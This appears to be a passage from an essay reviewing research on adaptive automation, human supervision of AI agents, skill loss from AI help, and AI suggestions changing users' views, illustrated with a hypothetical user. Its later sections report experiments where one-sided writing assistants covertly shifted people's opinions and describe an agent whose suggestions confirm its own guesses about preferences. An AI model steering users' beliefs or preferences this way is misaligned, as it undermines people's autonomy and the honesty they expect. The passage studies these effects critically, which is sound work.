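Leaving every choice to Ruth would keep her prepared, but it would give back much of the work she wanted to get rid of. Instead, the division of work can change over time. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, distinguish three arrangements. In static automation the division stays fixed, in adaptable automation the person changes it, and in adaptive automation the system changes it by itself.

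An adaptive system acts on a prediction about the person, as Ruth's agent did when it bought the ticket, but it predicts how much help she needs rather than what she wants. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) describe four kinds of trigger for such systems, which designers can also combine, in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*.

| Trigger | Example | Prediction about the person | Weakness |
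|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An aircraft's defences switch on when it begins an attack run | Anyone would need help at this point | The designer has to foresee the event |
| Model of the task and operator | The system returns a task after 40 minutes of automation | A typical person has stopped watching by then | People differ |
| Measured performance | An aid switches on when someone misses too many changes | Someone who is doing badly will go on doing badly | The system reacts only after mistakes |
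| Physiological signals | The system returns a task when brain signals suggest low engagement | The signal reflects attention or effort | One signal can have several causes |

Measured performance is an ambiguous trigger for moving tasks, though it seems the most direct one. Someone who keeps missing things may have too much to do and need the machine to take work away, or may have stopped paying attention, in which case the machine may need to hand work back. Two experiments led by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman used poor performance as a trigger for these opposite changes.

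### Handing a task back for ten minutes

The earlier experiment dealt with inattention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand. A computer looked after the engines, and participants were supposed to notice when it failed.

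Participants in every group caught few of these failures during the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, the system handed the engine task back to everyone in one group for ten minutes, regardless of performance. This shift was model-based because it was based on the assumption that anyone's attention would have slipped by then. In a second group, the system handed the task back only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the remaining participants.

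After the ten minutes, the computer took over the engines again. Both groups with adaptive automation caught significantly more of its failures than they had before the change, through the rest of the second session and into the third.

Bainbridge had suggested something very similar 13 years earlier, when she proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find the idea laughable, because companies automate plants to avoid manual control.

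It is less clear why the ten minutes helped. Participants may have refreshed their understanding of how the engines behaved, or the change may have reminded them that the engines mattered. A different kind of interruption might have worked as well, but no comparison group had one. Handing the task back to everyone on a schedule also improved monitoring, so the experiment gives designers little reason to measure each person's performance.

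Ruth's agent could use such a schedule. If it gave her one week's receipts to sort each month, she would probably notice that the previous week's lunches were in the wrong place. But she might resent it, because she uses the agent to avoid dealing with receipts. If it handed them back unasked, it would be overriding her decision to delegate them, even if it did so to help her oversee its work, so she would have to agree to the arrangement beforehand.

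### Taking a task away from someone who is overloaded

The 2009 experiment studied people who had too much to do. Sixteen participants ran five-minute reconnaissance missions with an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle. They identified targets from the air, steered the ground vehicle around obstacles and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever an icon on their map moved, as a measure of how well they were keeping track of the situation.

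In some missions, participants had no help. In others, an aid took over target identification halfway through. In the adaptive missions, the aid came on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map.

| Second half of the mission | No aid | Aid for everyone | Aid only after poor performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
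| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload for the whole mission, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that adaptive automation has benefits beyond those of ordinary automation. The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant for map changes and workload, but not for the questions.

But it is hard to see how adaptation could have caused them. When the radio task was difficult, every participant fell below the threshold, so everyone got the aid. When it was easier, three participants went without the aid in their first adaptive mission and one in the second, which makes four missions out of 64. In the other 60, the aid came on halfway through, exactly as it did when everyone received it. The advantage also remained when the researchers excluded the participants who had gone without the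 aid.

Nearly identical treatment produced quite different scores, and the paper doesn't explain why. The comparison with no aid is much more convincing. It shows that taking work away from a badly overloaded person can improve their awareness of everything else, though the lumberjack effect alone might suggest otherwise. But this aid never broke down, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could have gone back to identifying targets themselves.

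### Who should decide when to shift

A system can misjudge what someone needs, which is a reason to let the person decide, but Bailey and colleagues found that doing so has a drawback.

In their second experiment, 36 students watched the gauges, balanced fuel between tanks and used a joystick to keep a circle on a target. Half of them could press the space bar at any time to have the computer do the joystick task for ten seconds. Each of the others was paired with one of these students and received the same help at the same moments, but had no control over it.

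The students who controlled the help reported a workload of 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for their partners. They also did worse at balancing fuel, with an average error score of 183 compared with 128. Bailey and colleagues argue that deciding when to ask for help is itself a task, because the students had to keep judging their own performance while doing everything else.

The alternative in the first experiment was to let brain signals decide. Electrodes on the scalp measured electrical activity in three frequency bands, and the system calculated an index of engagement from them:

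engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta activity tends to increase with alertness, while alpha and theta activity tend to increase with relaxation and drowsiness. The system switched the joystick task between manual and automatic control to keep the index steady. Half of the 36 participants got switches based on their own brain signals, and the rest got switches based on someone else's.

Timing the help to a person's own brain signals rather than a stranger's made no significant difference to workload or to performance on any of the three tasks. The one exception was among people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. They remembered other instrument readings less well than the other participants when a stranger's signals controlled the switching, but about as well when their own signals did.

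Bailey and colleagues compared the two experiments and found that the brain-controlled system caused 20 percent less workload than the space bar, with no significant difference in performance. This result may be better evidence against making people press a key every ten seconds than for adaptive automation, which it is often taken to support. Most students in the second experiment used the automation only about 7 percent of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that longer periods of help might have suited them better.

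In a 2012 experiment by Sauer and colleagues, 36 participants trained for three hours and then supervised a simulated industrial process for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in noise. Particular events triggered a shift in automation for one group, and poor performance triggered it for another. The third group decided for themselves when to make the shift.

Performance did not clearly differ between the groups. People who decided on the shifts themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident than the other two groups. Those whose own poor performance triggered the shifts reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, suggests that operators may worry that the machine will take over whenever they falter.

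Bailey's and Sauer's results are consistent if the burden of control depends mainly on how often people have to exercise it. Decisions every few seconds compete with the task, but occasional decisions over four hours apparently don't. This agrees with earlier evidence that people rarely touch a dial while steering a robot arm but value choosing a partner's settings before a round begins. A system could also suggest a shift and let the person accept or refuse, although frequent suggestions would bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

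Neither experiment strongly favors one arrangement for keeping people ready to take over. Bailey's students caught 89 percent of the gauge failures when they controlled the help and 82 percent when they didn't, but that difference could be due to chance. Sauer's more active managers may have been better prepared for a breakdown because they were doing more of what a takeover requires, but their greater confidence doesn't prove that they were.

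### Adaptive automation across 35 studies

Johnson combined 35 studies of adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64 percent of people without it.

| Outcome | Average improvement (g) | 95% confidence interval |
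|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not stated |

These benefits are moderate, but better handling of failures would be especially useful because more static automation tends to make people worse at it. According to Johnson, physiological and similar measures of the person's state were the most effective triggers, followed by events. Measured performance was the least effective and least consistent. This ranking fits Sauer's results, but Johnson gives no figures for it.

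The meta-analysis has serious weaknesses. It compares adaptive automation with both static automation and no automation, so some of the benefit may come from having a machine's help rather than from changing the amount of help. It also counts systems in which the user makes the changes as adaptive, so its averages can't show whether the person or the machine should make them.

The reporting is poor too. All three confidence intervals are exactly the same width, which is surprising because they cover different outcomes, presumably measured in different sets of studies. Johnson describes a plan to report how much the studies' results varied but gives no figures. The paper doesn't list the 35 studies, and some that it cites are missing from its references. Johnson also says that Sauer and colleagues found no clear difference in performance "in a low-stress setting", although their participants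 worked in noise as well as quiet. The direction of the averages is believable, but designers shouldn't rely on their size.

### People who supervise AI agents

Most participants in these experiments watched a machine do one well-defined job. Someone supervising an AI agent has to judge different work each time, often without knowing what the right result looks like. The few experiments on supervising agents suggest that the problems Bainbridge described remain and that silent failures have become more important.

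Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and sometimes had a defect that they missed. The researchers recorded what participants looked at and clicked on, as well as signals such as heart rate.

Participants readily recognised faulty code when a check had failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and were highly confident that the code was fine. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect. Others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it, much like the people in Manzey's experiments who looked at the right reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

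People took the passed checks as a sign that nothing was wrong, as control room operators do when no alarm sounds. But some bugs are hard to find, and all the participants worked with the agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have found the same defects in code they had written themselves.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described behavior that closely resembles complacency. One had checked an AI system's work at first but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews didn't establish whether such alertness lasts beyond the immediate failure, so a single obvious mistake may improve Ruth's attention less than she expects.

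Constant watching is not a good solution either. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites with manipulative designs. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Bainbridge's operators, by contrast, lost track because too little happened.

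Their supervision still helped, mainly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping requires much less understanding than taking over, and it is a good response when it does little harm. Ruth can abandon a hotel search without losing anything, but if she stops her agent halfway through rearranging a week of meetings, she has to work out who it has already written to.

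Participants wanted the agent to do routine work such as finding information but wanted to make important decisions themselves, especially financial ones that are hard to undo. They were frustrated when the agent picked one of several reasonable options without asking. Their preferred division of work roughly matched the one Onnasch and colleagues made between analysing information and selecting an action, but participants wanted it because they cared about the decision, not to stay prepared for a breakdown.

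People can also supervise an agent before it starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits for their agents in advance and planned work with them, as well as watching them and reviewing the results. Planning together keeps the developer involved in choosing what to do. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that some developers assume an agent's plan accurately shows what it will do, so planning together can also give false reassurance.

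According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), several studies have found that agents perform better when a person can review and steer their work than when they act alone. But a person who steers an agent during a study is probably more attentive than one who has approved its work every day for six months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They present their claim as a position rather than an experimental finding, and their evidence comes mostly from older kinds of automation, other uses of AI and people's own reports.

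Their proposed remedies include rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and slowing the agent's work at certain points so that people have to think. An older idea is to plant errors for supervisors to find. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A planted error need not reduce trust if the system reveals it immediately afterwards. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then reveals to the screener that they were fake. The method works best when designers know what a dangerous error looks like, which is harder with an agent that handles many kinds of tasks.

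None of these studies of AI agents tested temporarily handing the task back to the person, the remedy that worked in 1996. Researchers could have a coding agent hand back the programming for ten minutes in the middle of a long session, then measure whether people catch more of the defects that pass every check.

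## Keeping the person's skill

Handing a task back for ten minutes only works if the person can still do it. Suppose Ruth's agent breaks down in April, when her expenses are due. She used to sort her own receipts, but she may have forgotten which lunches her company pays for. Her colleague Dan, who has had an agent since his first day, may never have known. Or Ruth may remember the rules but leave the receipts unsorted because she expects the agent to be back by Friday.

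The expenses are late in every case, but the remedies differ. If Ruth has forgotten the rules, she needs practice, while Dan needs someone to teach him. If Ruth is only waiting for help, she may need to hear that none is coming. Researchers have studied all of these effects, but mostly with help that people asked for, so their results are only indirect evidence about an assistant that helps unasked.

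### Forgetting how

Pilots are the classic case for studying how automation affects skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, which pilots switch on themselves when they want help. Without the automation, the pilots in the study still steered and scanned their instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step of the route and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

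In *Use It or Lose It*, Werfelman (2015) attributes this loss of skill to heavy use of automation, but the experiment can't establish the cause. It had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that had always flown by hand, so some of the pilots tested may never have been good at navigating without a map.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, without the doctor asking for help. Once the centres had it, they used it for some examinations but not others. Before it was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4 percent of patients examined without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval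 for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

The study had no comparison centres without the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, and tired doctors may miss more. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a specialist journal, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal of the opposite effect.

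Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were very experienced, the later period lasted only three months, and they still did about half their examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, suspected over-reliance was partly to blame. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the software pointing things out.

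### Never learning how

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school over four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with one that gave hints but not answers, and some without a chatbot. Both chatbots helped only when pupils asked.

According to KQED, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those working alone, but then scored 17 percent worse on a test taken without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly, but did no better or worse on the test than those who had worked alone.

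The two chatbots differed in more than their willingness to give answers. The researchers had given the tutor correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes. The ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong, so some of the harm may have come from bad explanations, which would be rarer with today's models. Pupils also took the test soon after practising, so it is unclear how long the difference lasted.

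Adults learning at work can have the same problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The developers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17 percent), and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

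Their scores varied a lot with how they had used the assistant.

| What the developer did | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant fix or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
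| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. The study is also limited because participants were told to work as fast as they could, which may have discouraged learning, and took the quiz right afterwards. jenniferplusplus calls the study weak but interesting in a 2026 review, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the study proves that AI makes people slower and less capable, as many readers concluded.

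*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result with a different task. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

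### Expecting help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens in the first minutes after people lose AI help. Participants solved a series of problems, either alone or with a chatbot that gave the correct answer on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

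| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve basic problems, but people in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing people beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. In that experiment, the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

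Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. Part of the gap may come from missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through a dozen similar problems. But missed practice less easily explains why the people who had used AI skipped problems more often in two of the experiments. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to feel that unaided work takes too long, but they didn't test this explanation directly. Participants were also paid the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist. The researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted as long as an hour.

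If the explanation is right, it probably applies to the Polish doctors too. It would also mean that an assistant can make people worse at tasks they know well how to do, just by being reliable.

### Why the attempt matters

Someone who tries a problem before getting help has to recall what she knows, finds out what she doesn't, and may make a mistake she can learn from. She loses that chance if help arrives before she tries, however good the explanation is. Shen and Tamkin found that the gap in quiz scores between developers with and without AI was largest on questions about debugging. The developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

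A person who asks for help has at least noticed a difficulty and put it into words. Some of the developers spent several minutes writing a single question while rereading the instructions. An assistant that anticipates the question removes this step too. Shen and Tamkin therefore expect a greater loss of learning from autocomplete and from agents that do the work themselves, but they tested neither.

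Help on request also leaves people free not to ask. In the improved fractions experiment, 12 percent of people with access to the chatbot reported never using it, and they solved 89 percent of the final problems. They were probably more confident or more motivated, so this doesn't show that avoiding the chatbot helped them. But an assistant that gave answers unasked would have taken away their chance to practise.

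None of these experiments compared the same help given unasked and on request, so the claim that people lose more skill when help is anticipatory is an inference. It seems fairly safe when the help comes before the person has tried, but less so when it comes afterwards, because people don't always know they have made a mistake, and an assistant that points it out could help them learn from it.

An assistant that predicts accurately can still keep a person from building skill. The coding assistant trained to write only the predictable parts of a program gives programmers more influence over what the program becomes, but those parts may be what a beginner needs to practise. If Ruth's agent answers the thirty easy emails each week and leaves her the ten difficult ones, that may suit Ruth, who has written thousands. With the same agent, Dan would have to answer the difficult emails without having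 learned on the easy ones.

### AI tutors in real courses

Several AI tutors have worked, so AI help does not always prevent learning. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Google's Gemini tutor in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Those pupils' test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than the others', enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

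This help falls somewhere between "unasked" and "on request." Teachers decided when pupils used the tutor and gave them opening questions, and pupils worked with it in pairs. About 76 percent of the tutor's messages contained a guiding question, and only 2.1 percent gave a solution.

The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, and Google was testing its own product. About a fifth of the pupils missed at least one of the two tests, according to figures in the AEA RCT Registry. The other classrooms continued their ordinary lessons, so the gain may partly come from working in pairs or from the novelty of the devices. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most.

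*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain among 7,200 students. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as coaches that asked questions and simulated companies that students could interview. Students had to start some of the tools themselves, while others were part of a class activity. Scores on exams taken without AI were 0.32 standard deviations higher than in classes that had not yet introduced the tools. Because the tools varied so much, the trial can't show which ones worked, and instructors who enjoy designing them may not be typical.

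*StudentBench* (2026) also compared AI and human tutors, in a more controlled setting. Students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study, learned about as much from an AI tutor as from a human one. They had already attempted a test and reviewed their mistakes before the tutoring began.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports on a trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. Half of the 30 instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their course websites (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The tutor gave help only when students asked for it. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29, which could more easily be due to chance. Students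 with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

Final grades are a poor measure of skill, since students can lose marks for work they don't hand in. With only 30 instructors, chance differences between them could also have affected the result. But 0.37 is a large loss, and the estimated loss for students whose parents hadn't been to university was more than twice that of other students.

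Li, Bray and colleagues think their trial succeeded because instructors designed the tools for their own students. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Maryland instructors also chose the tutor's materials and whether it taught directly or coached. How students used the help may matter more. In Maryland, about 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7 percent for feedback on the student's own work. In the successful trials, teachers mostly built the AI into work that students had to do anyway.

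It is too early to say how common lasting losses are outside such trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they learned.

### Leaving room for practice

An obvious remedy is to delay the help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested this with 334 students who had 25 minutes to study an economics text. One group could question an AI tutor from the start, another only after ten minutes, and a third not at all. Students with immediate access scored 0.34 standard deviations above those without a tutor. The delayed group did not score significantly higher than those without a tutor, although the researchers had expected the delay to help. The difference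 between the two tutor groups was 0.21 standard deviations and could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions once the wait ended, which may have interrupted their reading. They also had ten minutes less with the tutor, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the delay from that of shorter access. More importantly, a delay doesn't require students to attempt the work themselves. Most of the instructors in Li, Bray and colleagues' trial had students try a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. That seems a better rule, although the trial didn't test it separately.

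Hints can help people learn more from a mistake. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a maths practice program among more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee. After a wrong answer, one version displayed the worked solution, while the other had an AI tutor that took pupils through the problem step by step. Pupils could also ask this tutor for a first hint, which gave them a choice between the right first step and a plausible mistake. The paper calls the tutor proactive, and the tutor's response to mistakes is closer to anticipatory help than that of most tutors tested elsewhere.

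Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly but were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. A week later, among pupils who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on material from the first exercise, a marginally significant difference. Among pupils without the tutor, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who reached such a streak by 29 percentage points but had no detectable effect on scores a week later. A program that records a skill as "mastered" after a few correct answers may therefore be recording little lasting learning.

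Hints suit pupils better than they suit Ruth, who just wants her receipts filed. A personal agent should probably give hints only for skills its user has said she wants to learn or keep.

Scheduled practice without help is the natural way for Ruth to keep skills she already has. Short periods of manual control made people better at monitoring automation, but there is much less evidence that such periods preserve skill. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that people should practise the thinking a task requires as well as the actions. If Ruth wants to stay able to plan a journey, she should occasionally compare the routes and connections herself, because pressing "buy" on a train her agent has picked would preserve very little of that skill.

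The colonoscopy study is a reason to be cautious about this remedy. The doctors did about half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If it fell because they had become less watchful, more unaided examinations might not help unless the doctors also learned afterwards what they had missed.

The simplest approach is to ask people which skills they want to keep, but nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment. Many people would have an answer. Developers surveyed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) liked learning faster with AI, but often worried about over-reliance, gaps in their knowledge and poor problem-solving skills. When Ruth first hands over a task, her agent could ask "Do you want to stay able to do this yourself?" and arrange practice if she says yes.

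People can say which skills they value more reliably than they can judge whether they still have them. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Finished work is no better a guide to skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, notes that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work and differ in the skill they have gained. An occasional attempt without help is more informative than a person's own judgment or their AI-assisted work.

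### Skills worth giving up

People have long let machines take over some of their skills, often with good reason. Few adults regret being unable to extract a square root by hand, and keeping up an unneeded skill takes time that could be better spent. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect that remembering the exact form of a programming command will matter less as AI improves, but that people will still need to find errors and understand how a program works in order to check what the AI produces.

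Liu, Christian and colleagues reply that a skill can matter even if a machine does it perfectly, because other skills depend on it. A child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra. This is a good argument about children, but it doesn't show that a 50-year-old accountant should keep practicing long division.

A person can reasonably give up a skill if she can answer yes to these questions:

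1. If the help fails, can she manage until it returns, or relearn the skill in time?
2. Can she, or someone she trusts, check the machine's work without it?
3. Can she learn the other things she wants to learn without it?
4. Would she be content never to do it herself again?

Remembering phone numbers passes for nearly everyone, except for one or two numbers to use in an emergency. Spotting adenomas fails the second question, because the doctor is there partly to find what the software misses. Doing fractions fails the third question for a twelve-year-old. Ruth can probably forget the rules about lunches if her company's accountant checks every claim, but not if the agent's version goes straight to the tax office. Dan may need his employer's help to answer the questions, because it is hard for him to judge the value of a skill he has never had.

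Writing to her father easily passes the first three questions, but only Ruth can answer the fourth. Her agent can't infer the answer from how rarely she writes to him, because it may have been sending messages before she got around to writing them herself.

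## Keeping predictions from changing what the person wants

Suppose Ruth's agent has drafted a short message to her father every Sunday since September, and she has approved each one with a tap. By Christmas, its records suggest that she likes to keep in touch weekly, but without the drafts she might have called him, written one long letter or done nothing. If the agent treats her taps as evidence of what she wants, it starts to confirm its own prediction.

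### How a first guess confirms itself

Suppose a man orders dinner through an agent and doesn't care whether he gets curry or pizza. Each evening the agent suggests one of them. He accepts 70 percent of the time, because accepting takes one tap, and otherwise orders the other dish.

The agent's designer assumed that everyone has a favourite and orders it 70 percent of the time, whatever the agent suggests. The agent starts by estimating a 60 percent chance that the man prefers curry, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Each curry order multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each pizza order divides them by the same number. The agent always suggests the dish it estimates is more likely to be his favourite.

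In a typical ten evenings of curry suggestions, he orders seven curries and three pizzas. The odds on curry are then:

1.5 × (0.7/0.3)⁷⁻³ ≈ 44 to 1

The agent now assigns a 98 percent probability to him preferring curry. If it had started by assigning 60 percent to pizza, it would have ended at 98 percent for pizza with the same man.

If he orders pizza on the first evening, the agent's odds that he prefers curry fall below even, and it starts suggesting pizza. In the long run, its estimate converges on its first guess in 70 percent of cases and on the opposite in 30 percent, but never on the fact that he has no preference. After a year of curry he may even come to prefer it, which would make the agent's mistaken belief true.

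The agent mistakenly treats an accepted suggestion as a free choice. The experts in the Lumiere experiments made the same mistake when users tried features the experts had suggested. If the agent suggested curry and pizza equally often, at random, the man would order curry on 70 percent of the evenings when it suggested curry and 30 percent of the evenings when it suggested pizza. The average, 50 percent, shows that he has no preference, and the 40-point gap shows how strongly the suggestions influence him. Random suggestions would be a strange way to handle messages to Ruth's father, but her agent could at least keep a separate record of what she does unprompted and give it more weight.

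Accepting a prediction can be very weak evidence that it matches what a person wants, even when they have been asked to check it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for them from their notes, a paragraph of their own, or only a rating between 0 and 100. Participants were told to edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23 percent of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. Even when the model had only the rating and had to make up the reasons, they edited fewer than 30 percent. Many may have agreed with those reasons, but a system that learned from unedited text couldn't distinguish them from people who didn't bother to edit.

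### Writing suggestions that shift opinions

Suggestions can also change what people think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

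People with a one-sided assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its position in any given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The average shift in opinion was about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction (d = 0.22 and 0.19). Most people did not notice the slant. Even when the suggestions opposed their view, only 30 percent disagreed that they were balanced.

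The researchers asked people only at the end what they had thought before the task, and those answers had also moved towards the assistant's side. Since the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the groups should have started with similar views. The assistant therefore seems to have slightly changed what people remembered thinking, much as Ruth might come to believe she had always meant to go to the party.

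A follow-up appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools in the follow-up's first experiment. Suggestions in favour of testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted too.

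In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, participants' views moved towards the assistant's, while the control group's did not change. Telling some participants before writing, and others right afterwards, that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told people to be careful and found that "nothing helped".

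All these assistants were far more one-sided than a normal product should be. Nobody has measured whether the shift lasts for weeks. The experiments show that this kind of influence is possible and hard to notice, but not how much of it happens in ordinary use.

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking. AI suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. Writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and judged the suggestion instead. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. They usually kept a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it. One writer who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media ended up writing about its harms, because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

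These writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. In 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, people also wrote more about topics that had come up in the suggestions, even in sentences they typed themselves. This may be partly because the writers' topics shaped the suggestions, since the assistant continued whatever the writer had started.

Letting people form a view before they see a suggestion might help, but it may not be enough. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 33 percent of the time.

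### Whose preferences should count

A designer might reply that the system should simply give people what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why that instruction is incomplete. In the usual mathematical model, a person has one fixed reward function, which scores every outcome. In theirs, the scores depend on the person's current preferences, θ, and the system's actions help determine what θ will be next:

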